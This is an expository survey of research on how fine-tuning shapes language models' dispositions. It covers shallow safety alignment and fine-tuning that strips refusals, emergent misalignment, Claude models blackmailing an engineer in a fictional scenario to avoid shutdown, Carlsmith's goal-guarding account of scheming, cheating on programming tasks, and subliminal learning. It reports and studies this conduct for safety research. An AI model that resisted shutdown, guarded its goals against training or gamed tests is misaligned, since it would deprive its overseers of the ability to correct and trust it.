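A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

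Safety training can therefore achieve nearly all of its effect by making a few opening words more likely, and it seems to work this way. The KL divergence between each assistant and its base model was much higher at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones. The usual training methods do little to change the later tokens. People who write example answers don't start by helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately is never penalised for what it would have written if it had begun to help.

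Safety training that mainly changes the opening words of an answer is easy to reverse. The assistant gives the opening words of a compliant answer to a harmful request a very low probability, and gradient descent makes the largest updates for improbable tokens. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal made refusals more robust to some attacks. Penalising changes to the opening tokens also made refusals more resistant to fine-tuning.

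*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. But a model's ability to recognise harm is less shallow than its refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined a model's internal activity when a marker for the start of the assistant's turn appears in the middle of an answer. The activity at that marker clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improved as the answer got longer. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still recognise that a request is harmful, much as a model can keep a trace of a fact it no longer uses.

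### The pull of pretraining

If fine-tuning removes what safety training added, a model's behaviour should move back towards what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and derive it from a theory of data compression:

1. A model that predicts text can also compress it, by using short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 1/2 and 3 bits if p is 1/8. Better prediction means shorter codes, so training a model to predict its data amounts to training it to compress them.
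2. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. In the theory, it compresses all its training data together, and a larger dataset has more influence on the result.
3. Suppose a developer adds a small new dataset. The model then fits both its pretraining data and its alignment data less well. Under the theory's assumptions, the loss of fit is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset.
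4. The alignment data are far smaller than the pretraining data, so the model's fit to them suffers far more.

As a formula, where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much worse the model fits it:

|D_pretraining| · Δ_pretraining ≈ |D_alignment| · Δ_alignment

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data and the model's fit to them worsens by 0.001 bits per token, its fit to the alignment data worsens by about 1 bit per token. The change on the pretraining data is too small to notice, but on the alignment data the model assigns the right token about half the probability it did before. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

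The theory treats the model as if it trained on all three datasets at once. In practice a developer fine-tunes on the new data alone, and the gradient updates don't depend directly on how large the earlier datasets were. Any advantage of pretraining must come from how it shaped the weights, which the theory doesn't describe.

Ji's team fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs produced a lower error in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes very small (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This suggests that undoing fine-tuning is easier than doing it, but the error may have been lower only because the earlier copies wrote more predictable text.

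In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training were the safest at first, but they deteriorated fastest before levelling off. The unsafe examples would have made any model worse, so the evidence for elasticity is the pattern of the decline. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Some of a network's dispositions may therefore be quite hard to train away, but not necessarily the ones that developers added last.

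### Do values instilled early outlast post-training?

If the effects of early training last longest, developers might teach good values before post-training begins. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by adding text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, in an experiment that also tested bad examples. Each test question offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as resisting a shutdown. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra text chose it 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% and 9%. The benefit therefore survived, but the post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and a choice between two written options is a limited test of behaviour.

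*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding by Anthropic about its Claude 4 models, which had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the scenario the model acted on its own with software tools. The researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in one such scenario had a name other than Claude. In this account, safety training had never given the models a good disposition for such situations, rather than giving them one that they later lost.

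Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training did not reward blackmail, so it was a fairly weak test of their persistence.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) used a harder test. Its models acted as dispatchers who chose crews for trading ships, and could either follow a charter of rules or take the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90%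 of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The 164 examples were the only part of the fine-tuning data that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favoured profit. Comparing their number with the 190 million tokens can therefore make the early training look less effective than it was. The model also continued to endorse the charter in conversation about as often as before, so someone who had only interviewed it would have concluded that its values were intact.

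Reinforcement learning can also reward a model directly for breaking its rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, using documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that came in a particular format. After 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model that had not been trained on the constitution. After 120 steps the two models gave harmful answers about equally often. Some traits survived better. For example, the models trained on the constitution became hardly any more likely to lie, though the preference for American companies that it had taught them often weakened.

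### Misaligned, then realigned

Bad dispositions can also persist. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that some behaviours they had deliberately trained into language models outlasted later safety training. But the emergent misalignment that OpenAI's researchers studied was easy to remove. How completely a model recovers seems to depend on the model, the data and the test.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training them on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. The scores below run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful), and the original models averaged 0.07.

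| Model | After bad training | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, average of three sizes | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia, largest model | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Code, average of three sizes | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code, smallest model | 0.21 | 0.23 |

On average, the models recovered a little less than halfway. The largest trivia model recovered almost completely, while the smallest code model didn't recover at all. But the scoring was strict, because the researchers asked each question ten times and counted only the worst answer. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time would have about a 40% chance of giving at least one over ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Such a test can detect a weak remaining tendency to give harmful answers, but it overstates how often a user would see them.

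The models' descriptions of themselves recovered more than their behaviour did. The trivia models' score for harmful intentions, based on the options they said they would prefer in hypothetical situations, fell from 0.92 to 0.09, but their behaviour was worse than these answers suggested. The same was true of the dispatcher, which still endorsed its charter.

Misalignment can also disappear on general tests but remain on prompts that resemble the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

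The gap was much larger when the bad and good examples were mixed. With insecure code making up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions in the Python format. OpenAI's 75% threshold for insecure code may therefore depend more on the test than on the model, if none of the test questions resemble the bad data. The security-class control has a similar weakness, since GPT-4.1 models trained on that version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a classroom framing.

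### Could a model protect its own goals?

None of these models planned to change or to stay the same. A person can do a job they dislike for years and leave with their values intact, partly because they know why they are doing the job. The American prisoners in Korea signed petitions without being converted. A model that understood its training might conceivably keep its own goals in a similar way, by behaving as its developers want.

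Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examines this idea in the report *Scheming AIs* and calls it the goal-guarding hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if a model knows it is in training, has a goal that reaches beyond the current task, and aims for high reward, its goals after training will be close enough to its present ones that it would want them pursued. In the extreme version, which he calls crystallisation, its goals stop changing altogether. The reasoning is that gradient descent changes only what would improve the model's performance. If the model is already trying as hard as it can to get reward, a different goal wouldn't make it try harder, so training would improve only its skills.

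Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills are so separate. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. During the work, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever made the stacking go better than expected. Carlsmith suspects that the altruist would come to love well-stacked bricks and feel revulsion at badly stacked ones. He makes the same point with an animal rights activist who is attached to the same machine while working at a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. The activist would probably become less sensitive to the animals nearby, though Carlsmith can imagine enough of the old values surviving that the money would still reach the charities.

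A goal might also drift even if the strategy worked, a problem Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. A model that behaves well now so that it can make paperclips later would behave just as well if its goal were to make staples, so training would not favour either goal. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to adopt the strategy. Scheming also takes effort, which a model whose only goal was reward could spend on the task.

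Carlsmith finds the looser version of the hypothesis harder to dismiss, because a model might accept some change to its goals if resisting would change them more. He doesn't know how large the changes would be.

The disliked job is a poor comparison in one important respect. An employer can change what a worker does by offering pay, but can't directly change the worker's brain after every task to strengthen whatever produced the result. Gradient descent does roughly that to a model, and it can also change the weights behind the model's private reservations. A lesser difference is that the worker spends time away from the job.

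There is some evidence for the first half of the strategy. Vaugrante and colleagues cite earlier work in which models behaved as expected under observation and differently when they seemed to be unmonitored. It is much less clear that a goal can survive long training this way. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, knowing the rules mostly changed how the models justified breaking them. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The model without character training did so before 34% of its harmful answers. This looks more like a worker who has found a reason why a principle doesn't cover the job than one who guards the principle in private.

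### What decides whether a disposition lasts

Whether a disposition survives further training seems to depend on how much training produced it and at what stage, how much the new data overlap with it, and whether the new training ever tests it.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviour from pretraining was harder to remove by post-training than the reverse. But the amount of early training text matters less than one might expect. *Alignment Pretraining* compared a model that got extra text throughout base training with one that got about a tenth as much, only in the last 1%. After post-training, the second model was nearly as well behaved as the first, with 15.2% misaligned choices against 13.2%. In the shipping experiments, changing a small share of the fine-tuning data had more effect than large changes in the amount of earlier training text.

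How closely a situation resembles the further training helps to explain whether a disposition survives there. Khursheed's team also used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The character-trained models learned to cheat on other programming tasks, but on written tasks unlike the training they still cheated less than the original model. Bad dispositions follow the same pattern, since the 10,000 helpful conversations corrected GPT-4o's answers in conversation more thoroughly than its answers in code.

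Here, a training example tests a disposition if it rewards behaviour that conflicts with that disposition. The dispatchers kept to their charter until some of the examples put profit in conflict with the rules. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets the values an assistant expresses, and that later preference training on widely used datasets hardly changes them. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values, so training on them does not push the model's values to change. Training on pairs whose values differed more did shift the model's values.

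Refusals don't fit this account well. Alpaca and Dolly consist of ordinary requests, so training on them should hardly test a model's refusals, yet it weakened them. Safety training mostly affects the opening words of an answer, and every example in these datasets teaches the model to begin by helping. This overlap probably explains the weakening. A disposition can therefore weaken without being tested if it depends on something the new training changes.

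Difficult situations can also strengthen a disposition if training rewards the right response. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave an OpenAI model difficult situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and caution, and rewarded it for showing them. These situations made up 5% of its reinforcement learning data. When the researchers later trained the model to give bad medical advice, its behaviour in other areas worsened less than that of a model with the same amount of ordinary training. Training on text about good AIs had given the models in *Alignment Pretraining* no such protection. Rewarding a disposition in difficult situations may protect it better than training on descriptions of it, but the two experiments differed in many other ways, and Jagadeesh's team say they have not yet isolated the cause.

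Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on summaries of legal cases. Its honesty under pressure would probably survive if the training never rewarded it for misleading anyone. If one summary in fifty distorted the facts to please a client, the rest might do little to preserve that honesty. The assistant might still say it valued honesty and pass a general honesty test, so the developer would need to test its honesty in legal work for clients.

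## How well does human psychology predict the effects of training?

Developers can't test a fine-tuned assistant in every situation, so it would help if they could predict its behaviour from ordinary knowledge of people. Human psychology has correctly predicted some surprising results and completely missed others. The predictions have been best when based on what kind of person would write the training examples, rather than on how a person would respond to being taught them.

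### Training examples as evidence about character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic named this approach the persona selection model in February 2026. A network learns many personas because predicting text requires predicting how politicians, forum users and characters in novels talk. Post-training then selects the Assistant from these personas. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it is sensible to discuss the character's beliefs and goals, but riskier to attribute them to the author.

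This leads to a rule for predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Given a training example with a request x and an answer y, ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this more precise:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(example | character)

Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as 98.9% likely to be competent and well-meaning, 1% likely to be careless and 0.1% likely to be malicious. Suppose also that the well-meaning character leaves a security flaw in 2% of its programs, the careless one in 30% and the malicious one in 90%. The probabilities then change quickly as the model trains on flawed programs:

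| Flawed programs | Well-meaning | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 83.5% | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 42.7% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 26.8% | 72.4% |
| 5 | Below 0.01% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

Carelessness is the best explanation after two flawed programs, but a careless programmer would get most programs right, so malice soon becomes the more likely explanation if the flaws continue. This may be why models trained on insecure code become malicious instead of generally careless. But the result depends on the assumed numbers. If 90% of the careless character's programs had flaws, that character would stay ten times as likely as the malicious one however many examples the model saw.

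The rule also explains why training on the same code does less harm when the user asks for the flaw, as in the security-class control and inoculation prompting. All three characters would then be about equally likely to include the flaw, so the example is only weak evidence of which character wrote the code.

Marks and colleagues think the literal claim that fine-tuning is only updating on evidence is somewhat too strong. If it were true, the malicious character would be practically certain after 6,000 flawed programs, yet GPT-4o gave malicious answers to only a minority of questions.

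### Two questions about people

The original argument relies on how a person would change if someone taught them a behaviour, whereas the persona selection model relies on what we would infer about a person who behaved that way. The programmer's friends have known her for years and know why she is writing bad code, so they learn little about her character from her month of sabotage. A customer who knew only that every program she delivered had a hidden flaw would reasonably think she was a criminal. On the persona selection model, someone predicting the effects of fine-tuning should reason like the customer.

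Asking how the training would change a person can give a very different prediction from asking what kind of person would give the trained answers. A model fine-tuned on nineteenth-century bird names said that the United States has 38 states. A birdwatcher who learned those names wouldn't start to believe this. The model's answer makes sense if the training made it treat the Assistant as someone living in the nineteenth century.

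The second question also makes fast changes less surprising. Adults' characters change slowly, but someone's opinion of a stranger can change in a minute and change back when an innocent explanation turns up. The retention premise is about how people change, so it doesn't predict how quickly such an opinion should change.

Sometimes both questions give the same answer. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

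Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the persona selection model explains results that researchers already had and that surveyed experts had failed to predict. But Marks and colleagues also make some testable predictions. For example, developers might train a model to hide its system prompt by saying either "I don't know" or that it can't reveal the prompt. The first answer is a lie, so they expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

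Human psychology predicts one later result less well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits carried over to the Assistant, even though a story about a friendly human who likes to talk about crows is not direct evidence about an AI assistant. The paper suggests that the network represents the Assistant partly in the same way as it represents human characters. If so, a developer would have to consider which characters in the training data resemble the Assistant, as well as what the Assistant itself does.

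Neither question predicts how far a trait will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate at which a model shows a persona outside its training situations often follows from the rate inside them:

z_outside = a + b · z_inside

Here z is the rate converted to standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If a were −1.5 and b were 0.5, a model that showed the persona 50% of the time in training situations would show it about 7% of the time elsewhere, and one that showed it 98% of the time would show it about 31% of the time elsewhere. For unsafe personas, the slope b was steeper when the researchers restricted training to the network's earlier layers. A developer could use this relationship to estimate how far a persona will spread, but could not have predicted from human psychology that the choice of layers matters.

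### How much does the persona leave out?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains an AI's behaviour. At one extreme of the views they describe, the network is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

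An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why this is hard to settle. Researchers had the model continue a user's message in which the user tosses a coin to decide whether the model will solve a probability problem (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the base model typically showed no clear preference across variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into the other characters the network simulates.

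A model could also deceive people without simulating a liar. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know, but the system as a whole would be misleading its users, because it can also simulate Alice, who does know.

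Some mistakes are also unlike human ones. Language models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of apparent gibberish can make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limits of the language model as an author, not to the character it writes. Similarly, a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. This is plausible, but it makes the persona selection model harder to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could be attributed to the author's limits.

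*The Persona Selection Model* says that much larger amounts of post-training could teach networks goals that don't belong to any persona, as reinforcement learning already does in programs that learn chess from scratch. It reports no sign that the persona selection model became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but says that it could. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) accepts that personas have predicted some results well, but argues that they are already an incomplete account of how AI behaves and a risky basis for making much more capable systems safe.

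### Traits that pass through random-looking numbers

Subliminal learning is probably the clearest case that human psychology fails to predict. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

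A person could not come to love cats from reading a list of numbers, or infer from the list that a cat lover wrote it. Both versions of the human analogy therefore predict that training a model on the list will have no effect.

The arithmetic of gradient descent helps explain this result. In the earlier network with two weights, a teacher and a student might both start with weights of (0, 0). Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights to (1, 1), so it answers 1 to the trait question, (1, 0), and 1.4 to a number prompt, (0.6, 0.8). The student then trains only on the number prompt until it also answers 1.4. This moves its weights to (0.84, 1.12), close to the teacher's, so its answer to the trait question rises from 0 to 0.84.

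In a deep network, the same weight can have different functions in two models that started from different random values, so copying should work best between models with a shared starting point. Cloud's team found no transfer between models that started separately. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some. They trained many small Pythia students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference:

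| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In these models, a student can become more likely to name the teacher's animal without sharing the teacher's starting point, but the effect is much stronger when they share one. When students instead learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, student-teacher pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

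Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and that it depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, 50.4% of a Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves when the system prompt matched the one used in training, compared with 12.9% when there was no system prompt and 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the adapter isn't always necessary.

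They also found that part of the signal can be very simple. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that preserved only each number's frequency, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference. Students from another model family, OLMo, acquired only 5–36%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that transfer depends on the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

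Human concepts are more useful for predicting which traits transfer once some transfer has occurred. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested 30 traits in each of several categories and found that related traits increased together. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. Someone who knew that emerald is a shade of green could have guessed which answers would become more likely, but not that training on numbers would have this effect.

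The numbers are still evidence under Bayes' rule, because this particular network writes slightly different numbers when it simulates a cat lover. But a person can't estimate P(example | character) for a list of numbers by thinking about cat lovers; the estimate has to come from the network.

### New facts that models fail to use

Training spreads further in subliminal learning than it would in a person, but it can spread less when a model learns new facts. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland taught people and language models the same invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. The learners saw only neighbouring pairs, always in the same order. They might learn that Lincoln is better than Einstein, then have to judge whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln. Other questions required them to combine several facts.

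Of the 72 people, 54 learned the original facts well enough to be included. They answered 86–90% of the test questions correctly, depending on whether the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect. Three fine-tuned models with about 70 billion weights scored 73–79%. The models recalled the original facts perfectly, which the people did not, but scored at chance when the order of the names was reversed.

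Many of the people had turned the facts into a single ranked list without being told to. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the rest and answered faster. When the researchers put such a list in one model's prompt, the model answered almost perfectly. It could reason with the ranking, but fine-tuning on the separate facts hadn't led it to construct one.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Models do sometimes act on what they learn. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Seeing a fact in many forms may help a model use it more flexibly.

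These results make it hard to correct the human analogy with a simple rule, such as expecting networks to generalise more widely than people. A model trained to behave badly when writing code may also behave badly when giving marriage advice, yet fail to infer that Einstein is worse than Lincoln if Lincoln is better than Einstein.

### False answers without general dishonesty

A person who repeatedly argued for things they knew to be false would seem dishonest, so one might expect a model trained to do this to lie more in general. In July 2026, researchers tested this on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They gave it 400 blog posts and asked it to work out each writer's gender, and it was wrong for 29% of them. They then fine-tuned one copy on its wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, and another on its right answers. For a further comparison, they changed only the final word of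 correct answers, so that, for instance, the reasoning pointed to a woman but the answer was "male".

Both kinds of training changed the model's answers to 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese state censors, but the change was the same whether the training answers were true or false. A Gemma model showed the same pattern. The researchers then selected persuasive arguments for the wrong gender in cases where the model's internal activity often indicated the right one. Training on these arguments produced slightly more pro-government framing, but no more lying on a test that pressures models to lie. Telling the model that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

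This looks like a failure for the persona selection model, but that depends on how one applies the model. An honest person guessing a stranger's gender from a blog post would often be wrong, so a wrong guess is weak evidence of dishonesty. Someone whose answer contradicts their reasoning seems confused rather than deceitful. The false answers about mathematics and trivia that made other models broadly misaligned were much stronger evidence of dishonesty, since a competent assistant would rarely get such questions wrong by accident. But this distinction is easy to make after seeing the results. Before the experiment, two people who accepted the persona selection model could have made opposite predictions.

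### Dark traits in people and models

If fine-tuning selects a character, traits that tend to occur together in people should also occur together in models. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested this with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others strategically. They gave 318 people questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games in which they could lie for money. They also fine-tuned seven language models in eight ways each, for a total of 56. Each training dataset consisted of items from personality questionnaires, as few as 36, with the answers that score highest or lowest for a trait.

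The models trained towards dark traits also scored higher on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. Their answers showed less concern for other people's feelings, and they told more lies for gain. In dilemmas where the harmful act is wrong under both of the main moral theories, models trained on all three traits endorsed it 44% of the time, up from 22% before training. People who score high on these traits tend to answer in similar ways, so inferring other traits from one worked in this case.

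Human psychology predicted the effects of training less well for particular traits. All the dark models scored highest on Machiavellianism, even those trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic. Narcissistic models lied the most. The human data also linked lying to narcissism, but the statistical model behind that link predicted people's narcissism no better than guessing the average. According to the paper's abstract, pleasure at others' suffering best connects the three dark traits in people, but a lack of sympathy was more central in the paper's own analysis.

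The training also made the models less useful in general, because they learned to give very short answers. Most of the tests also asked for short answers, so the study shows that a character can carry over from one questionnaire to another, but it provides much less evidence about how the models would act in a real task. The study compares people who already differed, not people who had been trained, so it supports inferring one trait from another but not the claim that people and models change in the same way.

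### Should developers rely on human-likeness?

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, sees reasons both for and against expecting AIs to have human-like motives. One reason to expect them is that AIs learn from human text, so concepts such as honesty are available to shape what they want. Natural selection couldn't make early humans want genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. Researchers can also often interpret what they find inside networks, and developers have made reasonably well-behaved assistants without great difficulty. Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats an AI's strange behaviour as evidence of alien motives should also count its ordinary good behaviour as evidence against them.

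One reason to doubt the analogy is that networks differ greatly from brains and sometimes behave very oddly. In one test, an OpenAI model that was reasoning about whether to cheat kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions". Image classifiers correctly label most new photographs but can mislabel a slightly altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus. Similarly, a human analogy might work in ordinary situations but fail on inputs found by searching for failures.

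Being like a human wouldn't necessarily make an AI safe. Developers copy, test and retrain AIs in ways that would be wrong to impose on a person, and a human-like character might resent this treatment. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that safety doesn't require human-like motives, because developers don't need to build systems that pursue long-term goals as hard as possible. An assistant with some alien motives could still be safe if it followed instructions and didn't resist correction in the situations that matter. Carlsmith would prefer researchers to train models in many ways, see how their behaviour changes, and learn to predict it. That would work only if the models weren't deliberately hiding how they would behave.

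The table compares the predictions of both versions of the human analogy with what happened. Nobody recorded these predictions in advance, and researchers often publicise results because they are surprising, so the table can't show how often the analogy predicts correctly.

| Training | How would a person change if taught this? | What would we infer about a person who did this? | What happened to the model | Did the analogy help? |
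|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for unsuspecting customers | Better at writing it, otherwise much the same | Careless or malicious | Harmful answers on many subjects, though usually a minority | The inference gave the right direction, but not the rate |
| The same code, requested for a class | Little change | Helpful | Little broad change in GPT-4o, no benefit in a smaller Qwen model | Yes for GPT-4o |
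| Archaic bird names | Knows more about birds | Lives in the nineteenth century | Stated that the US has 38 states | Only the inference |
| Callous answers to questionnaires | Little change | Callous and manipulative | Dark traits rose together | The inference did, but not for particular traits |
| Numbers written by a model that loves cats | No change | Nothing | Sometimes preferred cats | No |
| A ranking, with each pair in one order | Can reverse the pairs | Knows the ranking | At chance on reversed pairs | No |
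| Wrong guesses about bloggers' gender | Little change | Mistaken, or possibly dishonest | No general dishonesty | The first question did, but the inference was ambiguous |
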